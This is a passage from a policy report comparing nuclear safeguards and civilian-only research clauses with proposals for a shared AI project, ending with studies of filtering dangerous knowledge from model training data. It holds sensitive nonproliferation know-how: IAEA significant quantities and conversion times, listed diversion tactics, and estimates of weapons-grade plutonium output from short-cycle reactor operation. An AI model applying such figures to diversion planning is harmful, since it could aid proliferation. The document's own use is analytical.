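All these exemptions rely on somebody knowing how much material there is. Under the model agreement, a state divides its nuclear plants into *material balance areas*, zones in which operators measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. The IAEA checks the state's accounts with measurements of its own. For each area it then works out the *material unaccounted for*:

opening stock + receipts and production − shipments and losses − measured closing stock

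Suppose a store begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. It should end the year with 90 kg. If inspectors find 89 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for, and they must decide whether the cause is theft or measurement error. Cameras and seals help show whether anyone moved material between inspections.

The IAEA uses the *significant quantity* to decide how large a loss of material matters. Its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines this as the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming the state has already built and tested the necessary plants and the rest of the weapon.

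| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds; 1–3 months from used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same as for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20%, including natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 3–12 months |
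| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The quantity sets the size of loss that inspectors try to detect, and the conversion time helps to set how often they must visit. They therefore need to visit a stock of separated plutonium far more often than a stock of fresh power-station fuel. The table also reflects the failure of denaturing, because the agency makes no allowance for the plutonium-240 in material from commercial power stations. The 8 kg figure applies to all plutonium with less than 80% plutonium-238, a different isotope that is rare in reactor fuel.

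Funding partly determines these thresholds. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the agency's figure, 8 kg for plutonium, is often mistaken for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes it as chronically underfunded. Member states therefore treat any change as a political question, even though a state might be able to build a weapon with less than 8 kg.

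Measurement error is a further problem at large plants. If a plant handled 800 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, 8 kg, a full significant quantity, could go missing without exceeding the margin of error. The glossary lists exploiting this error as a way to cheat, along with falsifying records, using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another site for an inspection.

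### What made a line possible

The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 considered control feasible because nobody could make atomic explosives without uranium. It said the problem would be vastly more difficult if clay or iron would do. Uranium and plutonium are also countable. If someone diverts a kilogram to a weapons workshop, an inspector can look for the shortfall in the civilian store, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place.

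Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to 4% or 90% without knowing what its owner plans to do with it, and the level shows roughly how far the material is from being usable in a bomb. Plutonium has no comparable scale, which is one reason inspectors so closely watch any that has been separated from used fuel.

The materials also have to pass through a few kinds of plant. The model agreement exempts mining, which the consultants had listed as dangerous, and concentrates inspection on the stages involving material that a state could readily make into a weapon. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are specialised enough that governments can list them, and a state can put its military work in separate buildings. The separation is incomplete, however, because the machines that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb.

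Material accounting also does not cover what people learn. An engineer who has run a civilian reprocessing plant knows how to run a military one, and inspectors cannot measure that knowledge. Euratom's secrecy rules covered knowledge, but they were meant to protect members' defence interests and did not stop a government from using the results of joint research in its own weapons programme.

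## Did the nuclear separation hold?

Most countries that accepted inspection kept their civilian nuclear material in civilian use. India did not accept inspection for most of its programme, and it made its first nuclear explosive with foreign help that it had promised to use only for peaceful purposes. Three decades later, it tried to separate the same programme into civilian and military parts.

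### Canada's reactor and India's test

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS. According to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (1996), a campaign group, its design followed NRX, a reactor at Chalk River in Ontario. NRX had already contributed to a British bomb. *Independence and Deterrence* (Gowing, 1974), the official history of the British programme, records that Canada sent Britain plutonium essential to its first nuclear test.

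The United States supplied the heavy water for CIRUS. Heavy water contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen and allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, so India did not need an enrichment plant. CIRUS started up in 1960. In 1964 India opened a plant at Trombay, near Bombay, to reprocess the used fuel. The plant followed an American design, according to *Fissile Materials in South Asia and the Implications of the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006).

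Both suppliers relied mainly on India's word. India promised to use the heavy water only to research and apply atomic energy "for peaceful purposes", as the American diplomat Schneider (1974) recalled in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable sent on the day of the test. But India and the United States had not agreed whether an explosion could be peaceful. Peaceful nuclear explosions were a respectable idea at the time, and the United States was itself testing nuclear explosives for digging canals and harbours.

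The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified documents, shows that in 1970 the State Department warned India that a "peaceful" nuclear explosion was indistinguishable from a weapons test and would violate the two countries' agreements. According to the same collection, India replied that it did not intend to build weapons but insisted on its freedom to use the technology for "any peaceful purposes", including explosives. At about the same time, Canadian officials stopped receiving statistics on India's plutonium production. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned India directly against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

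On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing about 6 kg of plutonium and described the test as peaceful. The test surprised the American government. In August 1972 its intelligence agencies had put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even", and they then produced less and less analysis on the subject. Closer accounting might not have caught the diversion. According to Schneider's cable, Canada's regulator had thought in 1972 that India could easily take enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

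Accounting would not have resolved the larger disagreement either, since American officials thought India had diverted something and India did not accept that it had. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) concluded that India had apparently done what the United States had warned it against. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, conceded to Canada's foreign minister that American nuclear safeguards had been "lousy", according to the State Department (1974) record of their conversation. The NPT's ban on nuclear explosives covered peaceful ones too, but India had refused to sign the treaty.

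Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, though the Soviet Union filled part of the gap. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which eventually required most buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. As a result, India was largely shut out of nuclear trade for 34 years, until 2009, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*. But India kept the option of building nuclear weapons, and it tested five more devices in 1998.

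### Sorting a mixed programme

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen that trade. Bush would persuade Congress and the other supplier countries to make an exception for India. India would separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspection. Singh presented the separation plan to parliament in March 2006.

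India's Ministry of External Affairs acknowledged how difficult the separation was in the plan itself, *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006). Other states with nuclear weapons had begun with dedicated military programmes, but India's weapons work had grown out of its nuclear power research and was still "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme".

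India defined a civilian facility as one that it had itself judged irrelevant to its weapons programme. The main test was whether inspection would harm national security. A facility that did no weapons work could still stay off the civilian list if it stood within a larger military site, and a reactor could supply the electricity grid and remain outside inspection. India also kept the sole right to classify any reactor it built in future.

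On this basis India offered 14 of its 22 thermal power reactors, counting those under construction. *Nuclear separation plan* (Varadarajan, 2006) gives the timetable.

| Reactors | State in 2006 | Year offered for inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Tarapur 1 and 2, Rajasthan 1 and 2 | Already under inspection | 2006 |
| Kudankulam 1 and 2 | Under construction by Russia | 2006 |
| Rajasthan 5 and 6 | Under construction | 2007 and 2008 |
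| Rajasthan 3 and 4 | Operating | 2010 |
| Kakrapar 1 and 2 | Operating | 2012 |
| Narora 1 and 2 | Operating | 2014 |
| Madras 1 and 2, Tarapur 3 and 4, Kaiga 1 to 4 | Operating or under construction | Outside inspection |

Only eight of the 14 reactors were new concessions, because India's contracts with foreign suppliers already required inspection of the other six. The ministry expected the share of thermal power capacity under inspection to rise from 19% to 65% by 2014. India also promised to shut down the CIRUS reactor in 2010, and it did.

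India kept most of the plants best suited to making bomb material off its civilian list. These included the enrichment plants, most reprocessing, the Dhruva plutonium production reactor and the fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume. Anil Kakodkar, then head of India's Department of Atomic Energy, said the breeders could not go on the list because the country needed them for both energy security and its nuclear deterrent (Ahmed 2017, *India's Nuclear Exceptionalism*). India declared nine research institutions civilian, including a cancer centre and a mathematics institute, but described them as irrelevant to inspection.

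India's separation left some civilian facilities outside inspection. In *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, Robertson and Carlson distinguish these from inspected civilian facilities and from military ones. The civilian reprocessing plant at Tarapur would be open to inspectors only in "campaign mode", during particular runs. Robertson and Carlson also warn that India's agreement with the IAEA lets India use some inspected items to produce material that inspectors do not control. They want India to give up those options and put the most sensitive parts of its power industry under permanent inspection.

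### Fuel for power stations, uranium for bombs

The critics' main objection was that help for civilian work is *fungible*. It can free a state's own resources for military work, even if civilian and military sites are perfectly separated. If India burned imported uranium in its inspected power stations, it could send more of its domestic uranium to the weapons programme while inspectors still accounted for every imported kilogram.

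In December 2005 K. Subrahmanyam, a former head of India's National Security Advisory Board, openly argued that India should classify as many power reactors as possible as civilian, so that they could run on imported fuel while the country saved its own uranium for making weapons-grade plutonium.

Mian and colleagues calculated that in 2006 India needed about 475 tonnes of natural uranium a year, roughly 430 for power reactors and 45 for plutonium production and enrichment. Its mines produced less than 300 tonnes. India was covering the difference from stocks, which would run out by 2007 unless it imported uranium or generated less electricity.

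The heavy-water reactors on the civilian list, including two already under inspection, would need about 300 tonnes of uranium a year. Imports would free that amount of India's own uranium. If a planned mine in Andhra Pradesh also opened, the facilities outside inspection would have 450–500 tonnes a year, leaving a surplus of 75–125 tonnes after 2014.

India could use the surplus in a power reactor. If the operators replaced the fuel about seven times as often as usual, before much plutonium-240 had built up, the spent fuel would contain weapons-grade plutonium. Mian and colleagues calculated that one 220-megawatt reactor run this way could make 150–200 kg a year, six to eight times India's rate at the time.

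The reactor would also use about 190 tonnes more uranium a year than in normal operation. India could reduce the extra demand to about 130 tonnes, just above the projected surplus, by reusing leftover uranium in its other reactors. The estimate depends on such details. *Fissile material in South Asia and implications of US-India nuclear deal*, a July 2006 draft by Mian and colleagues, had put the additional plutonium from power reactors at only 60–100 kg a year, because domestic uranium was limited.

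*Atoms for War?* (Tellis, 2006) disputed the premise, arguing that India had enough uranium for both power and weapons. India had about 78,000 tonnes in the ground. Even if it used a quarter of the core of each of its eight uninspected power reactors to make weapons material, all its reactors together would need at most about 36,000 tonnes over their remaining lives. The shortage came from limited mining and milling capacity, which India was already expanding. India also did not seem to want the largest possible arsenal, since it was separating only 24–40 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year, far less than it could have.

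Tellis counted the uranium India had in the ground, while Mian and colleagues counted how much reached its reactors each year. Tellis appears to have been right about the amount in the ground. By December 2024 India reported more than 425,000 tonnes of uranium oxide, five times its 2005 figure, according to South Asian Voices (2026). But India had to mine that uranium before its reactors could use it, and in July 2005 an Indian official told the BBC that the country had fuel only until the end of 2006 and would have had to start closing reactors without new supplies. Imports spared India a choice between electricity and weapons during those years, even if it could eventually have mined enough for both.

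So far India does not seem to have used the opening to make much more bomb material. Mian and colleagues put its stock of weapons-grade plutonium at about 500 kg in 2006. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* now estimates 700 kg, give or take 160. The Dhruva reactor alone could have produced more than that increase at the 20–25 kg a year projected in the 2006 draft. The comparison is rough, because both figures are outside estimates and India publishes none. The arsenal has grown from an estimated 40–50 warheads to about 170.

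India can also now produce weapons-grade plutonium faster. Its 500-megawatt prototype breeder reactor, which is not subject to inspection, started its first chain reaction on 6 April 2026, about 16 years late. An article in South Asian Voices, which gives a Pakistani view, estimates that the reactor could produce 140 kg a year. India may run it purely for power and fuel, but Pakistan has no means of checking. India is also still importing uranium. In 2026 the Canadian company Cameco agreed to sell it nearly 22 million pounds of uranium concentrate between 2027 and 2035, as Outlook Business reports in *India aims to expand nuclear capacity*.

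### Does civilian help lead to weapons programmes?

Political scientists have compared many countries to try to find out how often civilian help ends this way. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann assembled more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed up to 2000, covering reactors, materials, training and know-how. States that had signed more agreements were more likely to begin a weapons programme, especially if they also faced military threats, and more likely to acquire a bomb.

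The causation could run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a research reactor. Fuhrmann tried to allow for this by modelling the number of agreements and the pursuit of weapons together, and the relationship remained. But such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to test, and only a couple of dozen states have ever seriously explored nuclear weapons, so reclassifying one or two of them can change the results a good deal.

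Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that between 1954 and 2000, states with a power reactor in operation or under construction were not significantly more likely than other states to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Only five states began to pursue weapons after starting a power programme: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan.

Miller agrees that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also creates political obstacles. Foreign suppliers and inspectors are more likely to notice a secret weapons effort, and a country that depends on imported fuel and reactors has more to lose from sanctions. In the mid-1970s, for example, South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France while it was exploring a bomb. It gave up the plant after the United States and Canada threatened its civilian reactor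 deals.

These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. CIRUS, a research reactor, counts as assistance in Fuhrmann's data but would not count as a power programme in Miller's. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that states were more likely to acquire the bomb if they received weapons-grade material or help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design, but not if they received only ordinary civilian cooperation. The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about transfers like the Trombay reprocessing design than about a power station whose fuel the supplier controls. The evidence is weakest on training, which is part of most civilian cooperation and is hard to measure.

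### Civilian reactors with military customers

States that already had weapons programmes often separated civilian and military work less strictly than they required of others. Britain opened Calder Hall in 1956 as the first nuclear power station to supply electricity on an industrial scale, but its main purpose was to make plutonium for British bombs. France also combined the two at Marcoule, where its first reactors made plutonium for the military and some supplied the grid as well. France tested its first bomb in 1960. Neither country was breaking a promise, since Britain was outside Euratom until 1973 and the Euratom treaty left France free to build weapons.

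Using one reactor for both electricity and weapons plutonium made economic sense because its fuel produces plutonium as it generates heat for the turbines. But the weapons laboratory wants the fuel removed earlier than the power company does, so the operator has to favour one of them. India's weapons plutonium has come mainly from small dedicated reactors, with a lesser amount from power reactors, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2015).

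The United States generally kept its weapons reactors apart from its commercial ones, but since 2003 it has made an exception for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the explosive power of a warhead. Half of it decays in about 12 years, so the military needs a continuing supply. The government shut its last dedicated tritium reactor in 1988. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company, now places rods containing lithium in both reactors at its Watts Bar power station, having started with one. Neutrons turn some of the lithium into tritium, which a government plant in South Carolina extracts.

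American officials argued that the arrangement was acceptable because the reactors belonged to the government and because tritium, unlike plutonium, cannot sustain a chain reaction. Inspectors who count uranium and plutonium would have no reason to object. But foreign suppliers attach peaceful-use conditions to much of the uranium and enrichment technology on the market, so the government has to find fuel without them. It has drawn on old stocks of highly enriched uranium, diluted for use in reactors. The conditions have made the military work more awkward and expensive but have not prevented it.

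### What inspection caught

Among the states that renounced the bomb, the record is much better. West Germany, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands built substantial nuclear industries under Euratom inspection, and Japan did so under the IAEA. Some of these countries operated enrichment or reprocessing plants, but none of the five built a weapon. Inspection does not fully explain this, because several were under American protection and had little need of a bomb. In 1957 and 1958, France, Italy and West Germany held secret talks on making nuclear weapons together, and Charles de Gaulle, not Euratom, ended them after he returned to power.

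Most serious violations took place away from the declared material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme, partly on a site that the IAEA visited regularly. The agency had been checking what Iraq declared and had little authority to search for anything else. Iraq also planned to take highly enriched uranium from inspected reactor fuel for a crash bomb programme, but the war stopped it. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared work.

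In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency analysed samples which indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. This gave other governments time to respond, and a deal in 1994 froze the plutonium programme for eight years. But the agency had no power to make a government stop after reporting a violation, and North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

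Knowledge passed from civilian to military programmes more easily than material did. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for Urenco, a joint European venture in civilian enrichment, and used what he acquired there to build Pakistan's centrifuge programme, which was enriching uranium by 1982, according to Mian and colleagues.

Despite these failures, the division made it harder for most states to turn a civilian programme into a weapons programme unnoticed, and it slowed some of those that tried. It also helped make it normal for states to renounce nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do, although far more could build them.

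The division placed no comparable restraint on states that already had nuclear weapons. When Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace in 1953, the United States had a little over 1,000 warheads. By 1967 it had more than 31,000.

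## Do civilian-only rules hold in shared research and AI law?

Joint European research has mostly relied on purpose clauses, which are sentences in a treaty or funding law that limit the work to civilian or peaceful purposes. Nuclear inspectors can count plutonium, but purpose clauses usually have no inspectors to enforce them. Negotiators can agree on such a clause without settling what the technology can do, so it is an obvious candidate for a joint AI project. Several of these clauses have been in force long enough to have a track record.

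### CERN's fences

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has one of the strictest civilian-only rules. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, from the early 1950s, provides that the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The same article requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

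Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025) campaign for such rules in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses*, but the physicist John Ellis, who wrote their chapter on CERN, acknowledges that enforcement has limits. Some 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries do most of the work on CERN's projects. Member states have accepted the convention, and other countries sign agreements to use the results only for non-military purposes. CERN also vets institutes before working with them. Ellis recalls that one visit ended early because the hosts revealed that they worked on military lasers, and that CERN dropped another approach after learning that the institute worked on ballistic missiles.

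Some of CERN's partners do both military and civilian research. Fences divide their campuses, and only staff on the civilian side may collaborate with CERN. But Ellis concedes that CERN can hardly monitor whether every visiting scientist respects its peaceful mission. A fence keeps people and equipment apart, but it would not stop knowledge or a copy of a model's weights from crossing.

CERN's duty to publish its results probably does more to keep it civilian than rules separating civilian from military work. An army has little reason to place secret work in a laboratory that must publish it, so outsiders can be fairly confident that CERN is not doing any. Publication also lets every army read the results, which matters little for research on the Higgs boson. For a frontier model, publishing the results could mean permanently releasing the weights.

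CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from a European think tank, proposes protecting model weights and new algorithms from theft and running research programmes with different security requirements side by side. That is sensible, but it gives up the openness that makes CERN's civilian-only promise believable, so a CERN for AI would have to let somebody inspect its work instead.

CERN's clause has also allowed it to host teams from countries in conflict, including India and Pakistan, and Iran and the United States. But in 2024 CERN let its cooperation agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes lapse because of the war in Ukraine rather than a breach of the clause.

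### What counts as peaceful

The European Space Agency (ESA) has a looser rule than CERN, although its wording sounds as strict. Its 1975 convention commits it to cooperation "for exclusively peaceful purposes", but most spacefaring states take "peaceful" in space law to mean "non-aggressive". That reading allows satellites that guide troops or photograph an enemy's airfield. ESA has long worked on such systems. It oversaw the development of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, which includes an encrypted service that armed forces can use.

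In November 2025 ESA's members went further and committed more than €1 billion to the European Resilience from Space programme, which covers imaging, navigation and communications for security users. They did not have to amend the convention. India also used the word "peaceful" to defend its 1974 nuclear test, though its case was much weaker. An AI treaty that said only "peaceful" would let members argue that intelligence analysis, cyber defence and perhaps most military planning were allowed.

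### Forty years of civilian research money

The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, began in 2021 with a clearer rule that its research and innovation must focus exclusively on civil applications. Companies and universities could apply to the separate European Defence Fund for military work. The wording of the civilian rule left so little room for reinterpretation that the EU had to change the law when it wanted to depart from it.

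It did so in December 2025, when *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) made a "targeted exception" for parts of the European Innovation Council (EIC), the branch of Horizon Europe that finances young technology companies. One EIC scheme may now support products with potential dual uses, as long as the project also advances civilian use. Another may buy shares in companies that develop critical defence technologies. The European Parliament approved the change by 519 votes to 119, according to its *Incentivising defence-related investments in the EU budget* (2025).

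The EU opened funding under this exception in June 2026. Small companies working on dual-use AI can apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026). A separate €100 million call offers defence companies the first direct equity investment from an EU programme. The exception covers only these schemes, so most of Horizon Europe remains civilian until the programme ends in 2027.

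Horizon Europe's successor, for 2028–2034, will probably drop the general civilian-only rule. The Commission had suggested that only the EIC would be exempt. But the day after the Commission published its proposal in July 2025, the research commissioner confirmed that dual-use projects could get support across the whole programme, according to the news service Science|Business. Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme* reports that research ministers accepted the idea that September but wanted limits on it.

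The Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) sets out the governments' joint position of June 2026, which makes "dual-use by design" a general principle of the programme and caps the EIC's spending on defence. The European University Association objected that the text allows dual-use work even outside the calls dedicated to it, and would prefer to confine such work to clearly identified calls with strong safeguards (EUA, 2026).

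None of this is law yet. The Parliament's industry and research committee adopted its own position on 10 November 2026 (*EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation*, The Brussels Times, 2026), but a plenary vote and negotiations with the governments are still to come.

Opening the funding to defence has also narrowed who can take part. Only companies in the EU, Ukraine and a few closely associated countries such as Norway can apply for the new defence funding, and those under foreign control need guarantees approved by the state where they are based. The Commission may also impose restrictions on dual-use calls. In March 2026 the Parliament's defence committee voted 29 to five to keep Turkey out of the defence parts of the next programme, as Cyprus Mail's *Cypriot MEP proposal to exclude Turkey from defence programme approved* (2026) reports.

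CFG would like Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the early members of its proposed joint AI laboratory, CERN for AI, but companies based in those countries could not apply for the EU's new defence money. If a joint project dropped its civilian clause and came under similar rules, it might have to expel some members or exclude them from part of the work.

### Shared computers

The December 2025 regulation goes further on computing than on research grants, and shows that the EU intends its new shared computers to serve defence as well as science. Its preamble describes AI gigafactories, very large centres for training and running AI models, as future "key infrastructure" for AI in defence technologies. The regulation also adds them to the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for shared computing, and gives the defence industry as one reason for building them.

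That leaves open who gets time on them and on what terms. The EU already shares supercomputers through its EuroHPC partnership. It allocates up to half of their computing time, depending on how much it paid, and the host country or group of countries allocates the rest. A civilian-only condition on the EU's share would leave the hosts' share to national rules.

However, dividing the computing time would not stop a ministry from using a model that civilian researchers had trained on the shared computer, even if the ministry trained nothing there itself.

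### What AI law leaves out

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. As CMS's *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026) explains, this exclusion depends on purpose, so the same system can be exempt in one use and regulated in another. The exclusion applies in the same way to soldiers and private contractors.

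A company that sells a system for both military and civilian uses must comply with the Act from the start, but the army's own use of the system remains exempt. If a hospital and an army each ran a system built on the same shared model, with identical weights, the Act could apply to the hospital's system but not the army's. Lawmakers could avoid deciding whether a model is civilian or military because they were content to leave military use to national governments and international law. A treaty meant to keep a shared model out of military hands would need some control over military use too.

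The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024, including to countries outside Europe. The convention does not cover national defence. Its exemption for national security is narrower. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. In practice, each government is the first to judge its own activities.

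### From the army to the border police

Suppose a company builds a system for an army that finds people in drone footage and flags those who may be a threat. It trains the system on classified recordings from a war zone. Two years later, the country's border police borrow the system to look for people crossing away from official checkpoints. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, identifies border control as an area where military and civilian work overlap.

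The AI Act does not apply while only the army uses the system. It begins to apply when the police put the system to a civilian use, even briefly, as the lawyer Emanuele Gambula told Besliu (2026) in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. The preamble to the Act makes whoever uses the system for the new purpose responsible for bringing it into compliance. The Act's list of high-risk uses, which carry the heaviest duties, includes detecting or identifying people at a border and assessing the risk they pose. Police who used the system for these purposes would have to produce documents that nobody had a reason to write while only the army used it.

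| What the Act requires | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|
| A conformity assessment, which checks before use that the system meets the rules | The company had no duty to carry one out for an army |
| Records of where the training data came from and whether they suit the people the system will meet | The recordings are classified and come from a war zone |
| A technical file and a plan for managing risks | Any existing version deals with military risks |
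| An assessment of the effect on fundamental rights | The Act did not require one from the army |

Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that a check at this stage comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data or trained the model. Gambula replied that military systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operating standards. Meeting those standards may well show that a system works reliably for soldiers, but it is less likely to show how often the system would mistake a family seeking asylum for a threat.

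Police may also have more time to comply. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as border control. The Act, as adopted in 2024, also gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into compliance.

The police might try to avoid their duties under the AI Act by calling the operation a matter of national security, a term the Act does not define. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020, in cases about the mass retention of phone and internet data, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But somebody would have to bring a case, and they would first have to know that the police were using the system. Even when a border authority registers a high-risk system properly, the entry goes into a non-public part of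 the EU's database.

### Promises under pressure

The best argument for purpose clauses is that they influence what people do, with almost no drawbacks. More than 70 German universities and research institutes have one, according to Altmann and colleagues. Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, an accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, writes that many colleagues chose fundamental physics because it was not military. When DESY's directors asked in June 2024 whether the laboratory should remain purely civilian, people who wanted it to stay that way soon started a petition. Japan's defence ministry began to offer universities research money in 2015, and two years later the country's Science Council reaffirmed its 1950 pledge not to do military research.

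Attaching such a condition to funding can make it firmer. The European Defence Fund pays for weapons research, but according to CMS it will not fund systems that select and strike people without meaningful human control, so a company that wants the grant has to design for that control. But Besliu found that no EU institution has the authority to track what happens to a system after the funded project ends, so even this condition has limited reach.

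Governments, though, have tended to loosen these rules when they felt threatened or wanted a larger defence industry. Flanders effectively barred public money for military research at civilian institutions from the 1990s, allowed it in 2018 for anything but offensive weapons, and has since relaxed the rules again. Bavaria passed a law in 2024 that bans civil clauses at its universities. The EU's research programmes had been civilian for about 40 years, yet the first exception became law less than two years after the Commission's 2024 white paper on dual-use research. A rival government would most want to rely on such rules when countries feel threatened, which is when the rules are least reliable.

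The EU at least made its change publicly, through a proposal, a vote and a published law, which gave universities and foreign partners time to object or leave. Such a warning would also help members of a joint AI project, but less. If CERN dropped its clause, an army would still have to set up its experiments and wait for results. In an AI project, any member that held the weights could start military work with the finished model the same day, so the location of the weights would matter more than the notice period.

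Members may not even need to drop the clause, because Horizon Europe's rule covers the focus of the research it funds, not later projects that use the results. In October 2026 the Parliament approved AGILE, a €115 million programme for new defence technologies that will also support projects to adapt civilian technologies for defence, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026). A company could develop an image-recognition model with a civilian grant, comply with all the grant's terms, and then apply to AGILE for funding to put the model in a drone.

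## Can military capabilities be kept out of a model's weights?

Purpose clauses are fragile because the model can still do the work they forbid. If the shared weights lacked the capability, a broken promise would matter less, just as a state that seized low-enriched fuel would still need an enrichment plant to make a bomb. Developers can try to build such a model by filtering the training data, making a finished model unlearn something, or training a model so that chosen knowledge collects in a part of the network they can delete. In small models, filtering and deletion work well on scientific facts, but the evidence on hacking is much less encouraging.

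### Leaving material out

To filter training data, a developer chooses a subject the model should not know about, builds a classifier that recognises text on that subject, deletes whatever the classifier flags, and trains a model from scratch on the rest. Building the classifier is the hard part, because a training set holds at least hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read.

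The research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested this by filtering out training documents on biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how they filtered in two stages to save money. A word search picked out every document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. A small classifier then read only those documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had found, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase.

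They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) on 550 billion *tokens* (words or fragments of words). They tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology, leaving out the questions a model could answer by guesswork. On the original set, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% by chance. In the harder of two formats, where a model does not see the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

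The gap in the filtered models' knowledge also lasted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, or some 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood. O'Brien and colleagues do not consider this a large amount in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can probably run a few thousand. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power. The fairly harmless research collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

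Filtering by document is crude, because a harmless article can contain two dangerous sentences. Models learn from such fragments. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up basic French from stray phrases in English documents, as Rathi and Radford recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they removed medicine as a stand-in and tried to keep the rest of biology. They measured the result as a *compute slowdown*:

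computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly on medical text

Removing whole medical documents from the training data left the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing. Removing individual tokens instead reduced that fraction to less than a seven-thousandth. The token-filtered model scored at about chance on questions from medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The effect grew with the size of the model, which is a good sign for larger ones. These results do not show how hard it would be to teach the model medicine later, but on that measure filtering was ten times as durable as a leading unlearning method.

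Anthropic ran a filtering study in 2025, led by Chen, on knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford describe this kind of document filtering as highly effective and robust.

Some developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. This is easier than filtering web text because biological databases usually record which organism a sequence comes from. However, further training on the excluded genomes can improve some of Evo 2's dual-use capabilities.

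The protein study trains models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering and measures how much computing it takes to recover the lost ability. That figure would be more useful for a treaty than a number of training steps, because governments could compare it with the computing power each of them has.

### Unlearning

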